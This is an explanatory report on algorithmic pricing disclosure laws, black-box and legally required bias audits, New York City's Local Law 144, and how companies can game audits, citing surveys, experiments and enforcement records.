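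Many prices fall outside the law. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* lists exemptions for financial institutions covered by federal privacy law, companies governed by certain state insurance or financial laws, some discounts to existing subscribers, and ride services that use location only to calculate a fare from distance and time. As a result, a personalized loan rate will often carry no notice, even though it could cost someone far more than a personalized grocery price.

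The notice is well timed and well placed, because shoppers see it beside the price before they pay. But it doesn't show whether the price is higher or lower than other people's, by how much, or which data the seller used. Every seller that personalizes prices must display the same sentence, whether it gives a student a discount or charges a desperate traveler double, so the notice doesn't rank sellers the way a restaurant grade ranks restaurants. If most large sellers display it, it will give shoppers almost no help in comparing them.

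Shoppers who want to know more have to investigate, which few will do for a purchase as small as a carton of eggs. Talk of the Sound's *AG James Sounds Alarm on Secret Algorithmic Pricing as NY Disclosure Law* (2025) reported the attorney general's advice to compare app discounts with those other people get, and to compare an item's price before and after doing something the seller can track, such as searching for it elsewhere.

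A retailer might still stop using personal data to set prices if it thinks the notice will put customers off. Another could put the notice on every price to be safe, which would make it even less informative. Which response is more common matters more than whether sellers comply, because a seller can obey the law without changing its prices.

The penalty is $1,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to BCLP's *New York's Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms*. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. 20,000 missing notices could cost a seller $20 million if each price shown to each shopper counts, but only $1,000 if the whole pricing program counts as one violation. The attorney general must send a cease-and-desist letter first, so a seller may be tempted to wait for the letter before complying.

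### Restricting the practice instead

States have also been moving against surveillance pricing more broadly, with heightened enforcement and expanding legislation, according to *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk*, a Law360 article by attorneys at the law firm Steptoe. A law that bars sellers from using personal data to set prices resembles the CARD Act's fee limits more than its repayment notice, because it can help shoppers who don't read disclosures.

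The credit card result doesn't show that such a ban would save shoppers money overall. Agarwal and his co-authors pointed out that limiting a fee lowers total costs only if competition is imperfect and customers partly overlook the fee. Cardholders may overlook a late fee when they choose a card, but shoppers see the price of groceries before buying them, even though they can't see the prices other people get.

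A ban on personalized pricing would also take away personalized discounts. Suppose a store charges half its customers $12 for an item and the other half $8. If a ban leads it to charge everyone $10, half the customers save $2 and the others pay $2 more. Whether that is an improvement depends on who was paying $12. If the algorithm charged more to people with no other shop nearby, a ban would help those with the fewest alternatives, who benefit least from a notice. If it charged richer customers more, the ban would raise prices for poorer ones.

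Like a disclosure rule, a ban on personal pricing needs someone to detect violations. An honest seller would obey either law, but a dishonest one could secretly charge personal prices under a ban as easily as it could leave out a required notice.

### What record-keeping does to the people who keep the records

A company can disclose accurate information about an algorithm only if its employees record what the system does and how they built it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems to find out how this record-keeping changes their work.

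Fifty-eight of the 100 said that record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of those considered the change positive. Twenty-two said that employees behaved differently. One said colleagues recorded orders and customer details more carefully, and another said staff took documentation more seriously.

But 23 respondents said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. Some of this was ordinary reluctance or trouble with the software. In the most worrying account, staff altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. An outsider who saw only the audited records would have thought the organization was doing well. Sixteen respondents reported problems in their organization's records, such as missing details or inconsistencies.

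The survey can't show how common such practices are, because Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents through an online platform, most respondents had five years' experience or less, and people may be reluctant to admit that their employer falsifies records. The word "positive" also reflects the organization's point of view. When respondents could describe the changes in their own words, seven mentioned better compliance, four efficiency and only one fairness. Companies kept records mainly for their own purposes, and 74% used them to monitor or improve performance, so the records may omit what a refused applicant would need.

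### Readers other than customers

A disclosure requirement can work even if almost every customer ignores the notices. Suppose a seller shows personalized prices without the required notice to 100,000 shoppers, and each shopper independently has a 1 in 50,000 chance of recognizing the violation and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 86% (1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000). Losing the two shoppers expected to report it would barely affect the seller's revenue, but a single complaint can start an investigation.

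New York's law also makes the attorney general's case easier to prove. She needs to show only that the seller used personal data to set a price and left out the notice, not that the price harmed anyone. In January 2026 her office asked Instacart for information about its pricing after reports that shoppers were seeing substantially different prices, according to *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect*. Outsiders had found those differences through price tests, and the disclosure law gave the state a reason to ask what caused them.

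Litigants can use disclosures too. Published hiring audits and the reasons lenders give refused applicants may supply the early evidence a plaintiff needs before a court will order a company to hand over more information. New York's pricing law is less useful for litigation because shoppers can't sue under it themselves.

The complaint database has been useful to several groups. Dou and Roh found that banks with more mortgage complaints in 2013 faced more enforcement actions and larger settlements with the bureau over the next five years, so the complaints probably identified banks with real problems. Community groups used the database to learn about particular companies' practices. Reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organization, used the complaints for several stories, according to Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*.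 Companies also benefited, and Tal (2026), in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake*, called the customers' accounts a vital source of business intelligence for the financial industry.

In August 2026 the bureau announced that it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints, saying they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* adds that the bureau is dropping its data visualizations too. Complaints more than doubled, from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, and the bureau blamed abuse by credit-repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*).

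Borrowers may lose less from this than journalists and researchers do. The database did not include written accounts until 2015, so simpler facts, such as the bank's name and the type of problem, must have caused the fall in mortgage applications that began in 2014. Those facts are less useful than written accounts for finding a faulty algorithm. A count can show that a lender has many complaints about refusals, but a reporter might need the borrowers' own accounts to notice that the lender had turned them all down over the same paid-off debt.

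## What can an outside audit detect, and what can a company hide from it?

A single refusal can't show a pattern, so an auditor has to compare many cases. A black-box audit examines only a system's inputs and outputs.

### Changing one trait at a time

In the simplest audit design, the auditor sends a system two applications that differ in one trait. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, used this design on a popular Italian website that compares car insurance. They invented drivers who differed in birthplace, sex, age, city and other details, and submitted 7,680 queries over two weeks in January 2024. They randomized the order so that a price change partway through would not affect only one group of drivers. They also submitted some profiles twice to see how much quotes varied for the same driver.

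| Drivers compared | Cheapest quotes within €5 of each other | Median extra cost for the first driver |
|---|---|---|
| Same profile, submitted twice | 98% | €0 |
| Woman and man | 89% | €0 |
| Born in Rome and born in Milan | 25% | €8 |
| Born in Naples and born in Milan | 10% | €29 |
| Born in China and born in Milan | 10% | €103 |
| Born in Morocco and born in Milan | 0% | €125 |

Each pair of drivers had the same car, address and claims history, so the gaps between their quotes were almost certainly due to birthplace. But the drivers were invented, so the test doesn't show how many real customers paid more.

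An outside audit can also miss discrimination that works through a proxy. If an insurer ignores birthplace but charges more in neighborhoods where many immigrants live, two invented drivers who differ only in birthplace will get the same price at the same address. An auditor can look for this by keeping the driver the same and changing the address. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) analyzes ProPublica data of this kind, with quotes from 34 Illinois insurers for one imaginary schoolteacher across 923 zip codes. Price differences between addresses are harder to interpret, because accidents may cost more in some places. The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's analysis, arguing that its measure of risk was too crude.

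Another kind of audit runs a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers, through a company's commercial interface. Gender Shades did this with photographs of faces. A benchmark can show that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, which tests with invented insurance customers can't do because nobody knows the correct price for an invented driver. But the system's error rates may be different on customers' own photographs, which may be darker or blurrier than those in the benchmark.

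### What real users see

What people see on social media depends on what they did before, so auditors sometimes simulate users. They might create two accounts, have one watch dieting videos and the other cooking videos, and record what the platform recommends next. Auditors control each account's history, so they can tell what caused a difference in recommendations. But simulated users behave more simply than people do, and a platform may recognize them.

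Volunteers can instead donate records of what they saw, for example through a browser extension. These records show what real people received. But volunteers may not be typical users, and any two of them differ in so many ways that the auditor can seldom tell why they saw different things.

Advertising is especially hard to audit. If a job ad reaches more men than women, the platform's algorithm may favor men, but more men may also have been online, or other advertisers may have bid more to reach women. To rule these out, an auditor can run two ads at the same time, targeted at the same audience. Both ads face the same competitors and the same mix of people online, so a difference in who sees them points to the algorithm.

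In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired ads for for-profit colleges, where Black students are a larger share of enrollment, with ads for public colleges. They chose colleges that offered online degrees and were not very selective, so that location and qualifications would matter little. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people an ad reaches, but it does report their region. The researchers therefore used voter records that list race to build an audience of White people from some regions and Black people from others, then inferred each viewer's race from their region. They found that Meta delivered the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users.

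An audit that compares paired ads can detect only differences in how an algorithm delivers them. If the algorithm steers both ads away from Black users to the same degree, the comparison won't detect it.

An auditor with internal data can check every decision instead of a sample, see which inputs the model uses, and test whether a less discriminatory alternative would predict equally well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than that. Internal data also has gaps, since a lender's files show which borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

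### How many cases an audit needs

A small audit can easily miss a real gap. To compare two groups' approval rates, p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so when there is no gap, the audit will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so when there is a gap of the expected size, the audit will detect it 80% of the time. For approval rates of 60% and 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 385. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so an auditor should plan for about 390 in each group.

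| Approval rates | People needed in each group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | about 390 | 0.83 |
| 60% and 55% | about 1,530 | 0.92 |
| 60% and 58% | about 9,500 | 0.97 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. All three gaps are real, yet all three pass the four-fifths rule.

With 100 people in each group, an audit would miss the 10-point gap about 70% of the time. So a company that announces an audit "found no significant difference" should also say how many cases the auditor tested.

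The formula assumes that each case adds new information. Insurance quotes often don't, because a company always gives the same profile the same price at a given moment, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* adjusts its statistics for this. Sending one profile 390 times would reveal no more than sending it once, so the auditor needs many different profiles.

### Working out who belongs to which group

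Many companies do not record their customers' race, and only a few US states list it in public voter records, so auditors often have to estimate it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from a person's surname and address. Suppose half the people in a state with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and Black residents are three times as likely as White residents to live in a particular neighborhood. A woman with that surname in that neighborhood then has a 75% chance of being Black (3 ÷ (3 + 1)). Auditors often estimate sex from first names.

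*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) measured the surname method's errors on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. The study assigned a voter a race when the method put the probability of that race above 50%. About 47% of the people labeled Black were White, and about 14% of the people labeled White were Black.

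Errors this large can hide most of a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. If half the people an auditor labels Black are really White, and 15% of those she labels White are really Black, she will measure approval rates of 58.5% for White applicants and 55% for Black applicants. In her data, the 10-point gap shrinks to 3.5 points, and the impact ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.94. She would need about 3,100 people in each group to detect the gap, instead of 390 with correct labels.

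This example assumes that mislabeled people are typical of their real group, which may not be true. White people whom the method labels Black tend to live in mostly Black neighborhoods, and a lender may treat those neighborhoods differently. For paired ads, Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, labeling errors can shrink a skew but not create one. They also cited research on Uber users in which estimated race sometimes understated and sometimes overstated disparities.

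An auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for the errors. In simulations, this correction revealed skews that an ordinary test had missed. But she has to measure the error rates among the people in her audit, since rates from North Carolina may be badly wrong for California.

### Passing the audit without changing the model

Everything so far assumes that the company answers the auditor honestly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum number of answers a dishonest company would have to change to pass the audit. That number is the part of the gap between the two groups that exceeds the auditor's limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group.

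Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 test applications, 200 from each group, and fails the lender if the approval rates differ by more than 5 percentage points. If the real gap is 6 points, the lender can pass by changing its answers to two test applications (0.01 × 200), without changing its model or real applicants' chances of approval.

The auditor can set traps by including applications whose true results she already knows, perhaps because real customers submitted them earlier. If 20 of the 400 applications are traps that the lender can't recognize, and the lender changes two answers, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of catching at least one change (1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰). If the real gap were 10 points, the lender would have to change ten answers, and her chance would rise to about 40%.

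A company can do this only if it knows which questions come from the auditor, and regulators often announce their audits. Meta used such knowledge, according to a 2025 Reuters report that Godinot and colleagues describe. It tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for in its public ad library when they looked for scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads they turned up. Regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

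A company can also mislead an auditor when it explains how its model works. Suppose a lender uses a complicated model that scores women lower, but tells the auditor that it refuses anyone who earns less than $40,000. If that rule matches 95% of the model's decisions, the explanation will look accurate, but the discrimination may lie in the other 5%. *Fairwashing* (2019) shows how a company could search for simple models that make mostly the same decisions as its own but look fairer. Researchers now also use "fairwashing" to mean giving auditors fairer answers than customers get.

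### What makes deception harder

A company can run a fair model for auditors and an unfair one for customers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) proved that if all the answers come through an interface the company controls, the auditor cannot distinguish this company from an honest one, no matter how many questions the auditor asks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as an advantage of black-box audits that their results match how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if auditors and customers get the same system.

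Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing the company's answers with a second source that it doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. The method can still work when the sources don't match perfectly. In a test on a standard research dataset, the auditor guessed people's sex from their names with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 cross-checks in a total of 750 queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. The figures for how often honest sources disagree must not come from the company, because it could then pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

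A company that answers an auditor truthfully can still change how it treats people the auditor didn't ask about. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) measures this freedom by how far a fairness score could move without changing any answer already given. Suppose an auditor sees a lender refuse someone earning $39,000 and approve someone earning $41,000. If the lender uses a single income cutoff, the cutoff must stay between those two incomes, so few other decisions can change. With a very flexible model, the lender could keep the same two answers and treat everyone else in almost any way.

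Auditors can also use what they already know. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that the auditor decide in advance which answers would be plausible, so that she can spot a suspicious set. This works only if the company doesn't know exactly what she expects.

Another remedy, proposed by Godinot and colleagues, is to make the company answer a much larger set of applications and use cryptography to let the auditor retrieve some of the answers without the company learning which. If the lender in the example had to answer 4,000 applications instead of 400, it would have to falsify about 20 answers instead of two, giving the auditor more chances to catch it. Other researchers propose mathematical proofs that a model meets a fairness standard, which wouldn't require the company to reveal the model. These proofs need the company's cooperation and can take a lot of computing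 power.

Surprise tests need less technology. An auditor who looks like an ordinary customer gets the same answers as a real one, at least until the company notices her. The Italian insurance website blocked automated queries even though Rondina and colleagues kept changing their internet addresses, so the researchers had to enter some profiles by hand and drop others.

An auditor with access to internal records can compare the answers a company gives in tests with its decisions about real applicants. This is probably the most direct check, but employees can falsify records, as one worker in the record-keeping survey described.

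These remedies all assume that the auditor is honest, which is less certain when the company pays her. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers joint audits by several parties, one of whom may secretly work for the company.

### When the audited model changes

Some audit findings hold for years. When Rondina and colleagues repeated a 2021 study, birthplace still affected prices. But an audit shows how a system behaved on the day of the test, and a company that rents a language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google doesn't control when the model changes.

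Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated an audit over 13 months to see whether its results would still hold. Each language model read a startup's pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which suggested their sex and one of six origins. Facchini submitted each of the 216 combinations to every model 25 times. The audit made 248,400 queries in all, to models from four providers in September 2025 and from five in September and October 2026.

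By September 2026, two of the four original models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Facchini could retest only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was still offered under the same name. Given the same prompts, it now favored founders from elite universities by about €13,000, down from about €17,000. A preference for founders with French names over White American ones had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005). Facchini tested GPT-4.1 again five weeks later and detected no further change.

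The evidence about GPT-4.1 is limited. When Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of queries, as the independent cases, none of the nine effects individually showed a significant change. Facchini also could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

The preference for elite universities appeared in every model on every date. Facchini used it because it was large enough to track, and doesn't claim that it is unfair, since a degree may be informative about a founder. Its form could change a great deal between versions. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, however, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported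 that the preference had weakened.

Providers promised between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months for models that Facchini had audited, but each gave three. On October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model, so an audit of the old one no longer described what customers got under that name. Google announced the change on its website but not in the model's responses.

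Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the provider changes the model, instead of once a year, and recording which version produced each response. The study covers a single task, but the recommendation would make sense even if most updates were harmless, because a company can't know that without testing. This is easier for a lender that runs its own model, since it decides when the model changes.

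### Who is allowed to look

Surprise tests often break a website's rules, because many sites ban fake accounts and automated data collection. American researchers used to worry that this could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Several who wanted to test job sites with invented applicants sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that violating a site's terms of service is not by itself a crime under that law. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in another case in 2021.

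Companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads using data from volunteers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used automated data collection to study hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the suit after eight months, but the threat of legal bills could deter a small research group.

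*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit systems in fields such as finance and health, and identifies access and legal immunity as two privileges that help auditors do their work. No general federal law gives either to people who audit algorithms.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, and the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The law doesn't help researchers who want to audit a lender or a tenant-screening company.

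The Commission has begun to enforce the law on researchers' access to data that is already public. In a decision against X, it found that the company had obstructed researchers with narrow eligibility rules, delays and tight quotas. Platforms may not ban research scraping by contract, restrict research through pricing, or turn researchers away because of where they live or work, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. On July 16, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reported.

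Internal data is much harder to get. Researchers must belong to a research institution, study risks to society that the law covers, protect the data and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). National regulators vet the requests, and Ireland's handles most of them because most large platforms have their EU base there. The European Commission reported that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026. They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller summarized in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

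## Do audits required by law work?

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion, is the best test so far of whether legally required audits help the people an algorithm scores.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit results on their websites. They must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool's use and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

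The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor calculates. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants, and compares groups in the same way.

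The scoring rate can miss a gap in who gets interviewed, which is what matters to applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 500 from each of two groups, and 250 in each group score above the median. The groups' scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 of them come from one group and 30 from the other, the groups' selection rates are 14% and 6%, and the ratio is 0.43.

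Small groups cause a different problem, because a single selection can change their impact ratio substantially. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

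The law sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

Fines are small for each violation but can add up, because each day of use is a separate violation. The Rules of the City of New York set them at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 after that. An employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,000. If it had a 1% chance of being fined, its expected penalty would be about $5,500.

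### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the department's rules, a tool meets that description if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight, even though another employer using the same model may need an audit.

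For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Interviewees also said it was very difficult to get data from employers and vendors. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually built the model and often holds the records.

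The interviews show how the system worked from the inside, but not how common each problem was. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and not every auditor agreed to take part. Some of the researchers had submitted comments to the city while it was writing the rules, so they were not disinterested.

### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the required documents. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched company websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

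| | Employers searched | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the other 380 were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool is out of scope. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have kept its audit results private, or posted them where the students didn't look. Employers may send the notices by mail or email, and the students wouldn't have seen those because they didn't apply for jobs.

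Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest were required to. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere.

The sample leaned toward professional jobs because it came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. Compliance may differ among retailers or warehouses. Even so, the students clicked through more than a dozen pages on a typical search and often found nothing, which is a problem for a law that relies on applicants using the information.

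Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were publishing good results and withholding bad ones. Auditors in the Groves interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began searching, one employer in the city had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.80.

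An employer has a good reason to withhold such a report. Publishing a low ratio is legal under Local Law 144, but it gives a plaintiff evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. The same risk discourages employers from commissioning an audit at all, since they can't be forced to hand over a figure that nobody has calculated.

### What the published audits contain

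Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. New York City keeps no public collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry survey found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Such software doesn't always score people, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

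Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is much higher than the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386, partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit like those in the department's examples contains 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.80, independently of the others, about 40% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The larger and later sample could account for the rest of the difference.

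Missing information made the ratios hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the tool had scored people whose race or sex was unknown, and in several there were more unknown people than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group. If a group has a applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and x more people have unknown demographics, the group's true selection rate lies between

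s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 60% of group A and 54 of 100 people in group B, for a ratio of 0.90. If another 20 applicants of unknown race all belonged to group B, its true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75, if none of them were selected, to 1.03, if all were. In the worst case of this kind, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might have been below 0.80, though they acknowledged that people with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

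Some audits revealed nothing about the tool in use. The city lets an auditor use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't systematically differ between groups, so an audit that uses them will tend to make the tool look fair however it treats real people.

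The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, as long as each employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some underlying results. Readers often can't tell how much of the data in such a report came from the employer that posted it.

Pooling can conceal a gap in a particular job as well.

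| Role | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group B's rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 60 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 108 of 200 | 0.90 |

An auditor who combined the two roles would report a comfortable 0.90 for group B, even though its members were being rejected for the finance jobs. This seems to happen in practice. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that more than a quarter of Black job seekers' applications went to positions where the algorithm's results would trigger federal scrutiny. The same research, from Stanford and two other universities, shows that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit and still discriminate in particular roles, according to Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't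 mean it's fair*.

These studies can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and the reports rarely disclosed whether the tool had changed in between. Some new reports reused the old data. Others replaced the earlier report at the same web address, which erased the record researchers needed to compare them.

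The best-documented change is that some employers stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described employers avoiding them even though the city had not yet enforced the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. A recruiter skimming résumés may be more biased than the software was, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiter.

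### The city checks the paperwork

The department depends on complaints to find violations, but an applicant who sees no notice can't tell whether there is anything to complain about. In June 2025, Commissioner Mayuga told the city council that the department had not received many complaints (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said it had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job, and was taking an "education-first approach".

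In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The department had examined audits posted by 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The auditors also tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department.

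The 17 were potential violations, and a tribunal might have dismissed some of them. But even if half were mistaken, the department would have missed most of the genuine ones. Its staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. They failed at reading documents, which takes far less skill than testing an algorithm.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and see demonstrations of their tools. It also got a larger budget, more staff, and a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, was formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies in November to expect more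 aggressive enforcement and to list the hiring tools they use.

So far these are changes in the department's capacity. No fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by late 2026, and much of the department's new work on algorithms concerns personalized prices and customer-service chatbots. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

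### The company chooses and pays the auditor

Even if the city enforced the law better, employers would still choose their own auditors. The department's rules disqualify an auditor who helped build or sell the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. They don't treat the audit fee as a conflict of interest, yet an auditor who reports an embarrassing ratio may be replaced the next year by a more accommodating one. The reviewer whom Meta pays under its housing-advertising settlement has a similar conflict.

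An auditor can please a client without reporting any false numbers, by choosing which months of data to include, which employers to pool, or how to treat people of unknown race. Suppose a tool's results vary by chance, and it has only a 30% chance of passing on any one set of data. A company that tries five independent sets and publishes only the best result has an 83% chance of a pass (1 − 0.7⁵).

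### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence about this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new arrangement, while the rest went on hiring and paying their own auditors.

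For the chosen plants, the experiment changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same smokestacks again.
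- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

The technicians also made unannounced re-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would let their clients pass.

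Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

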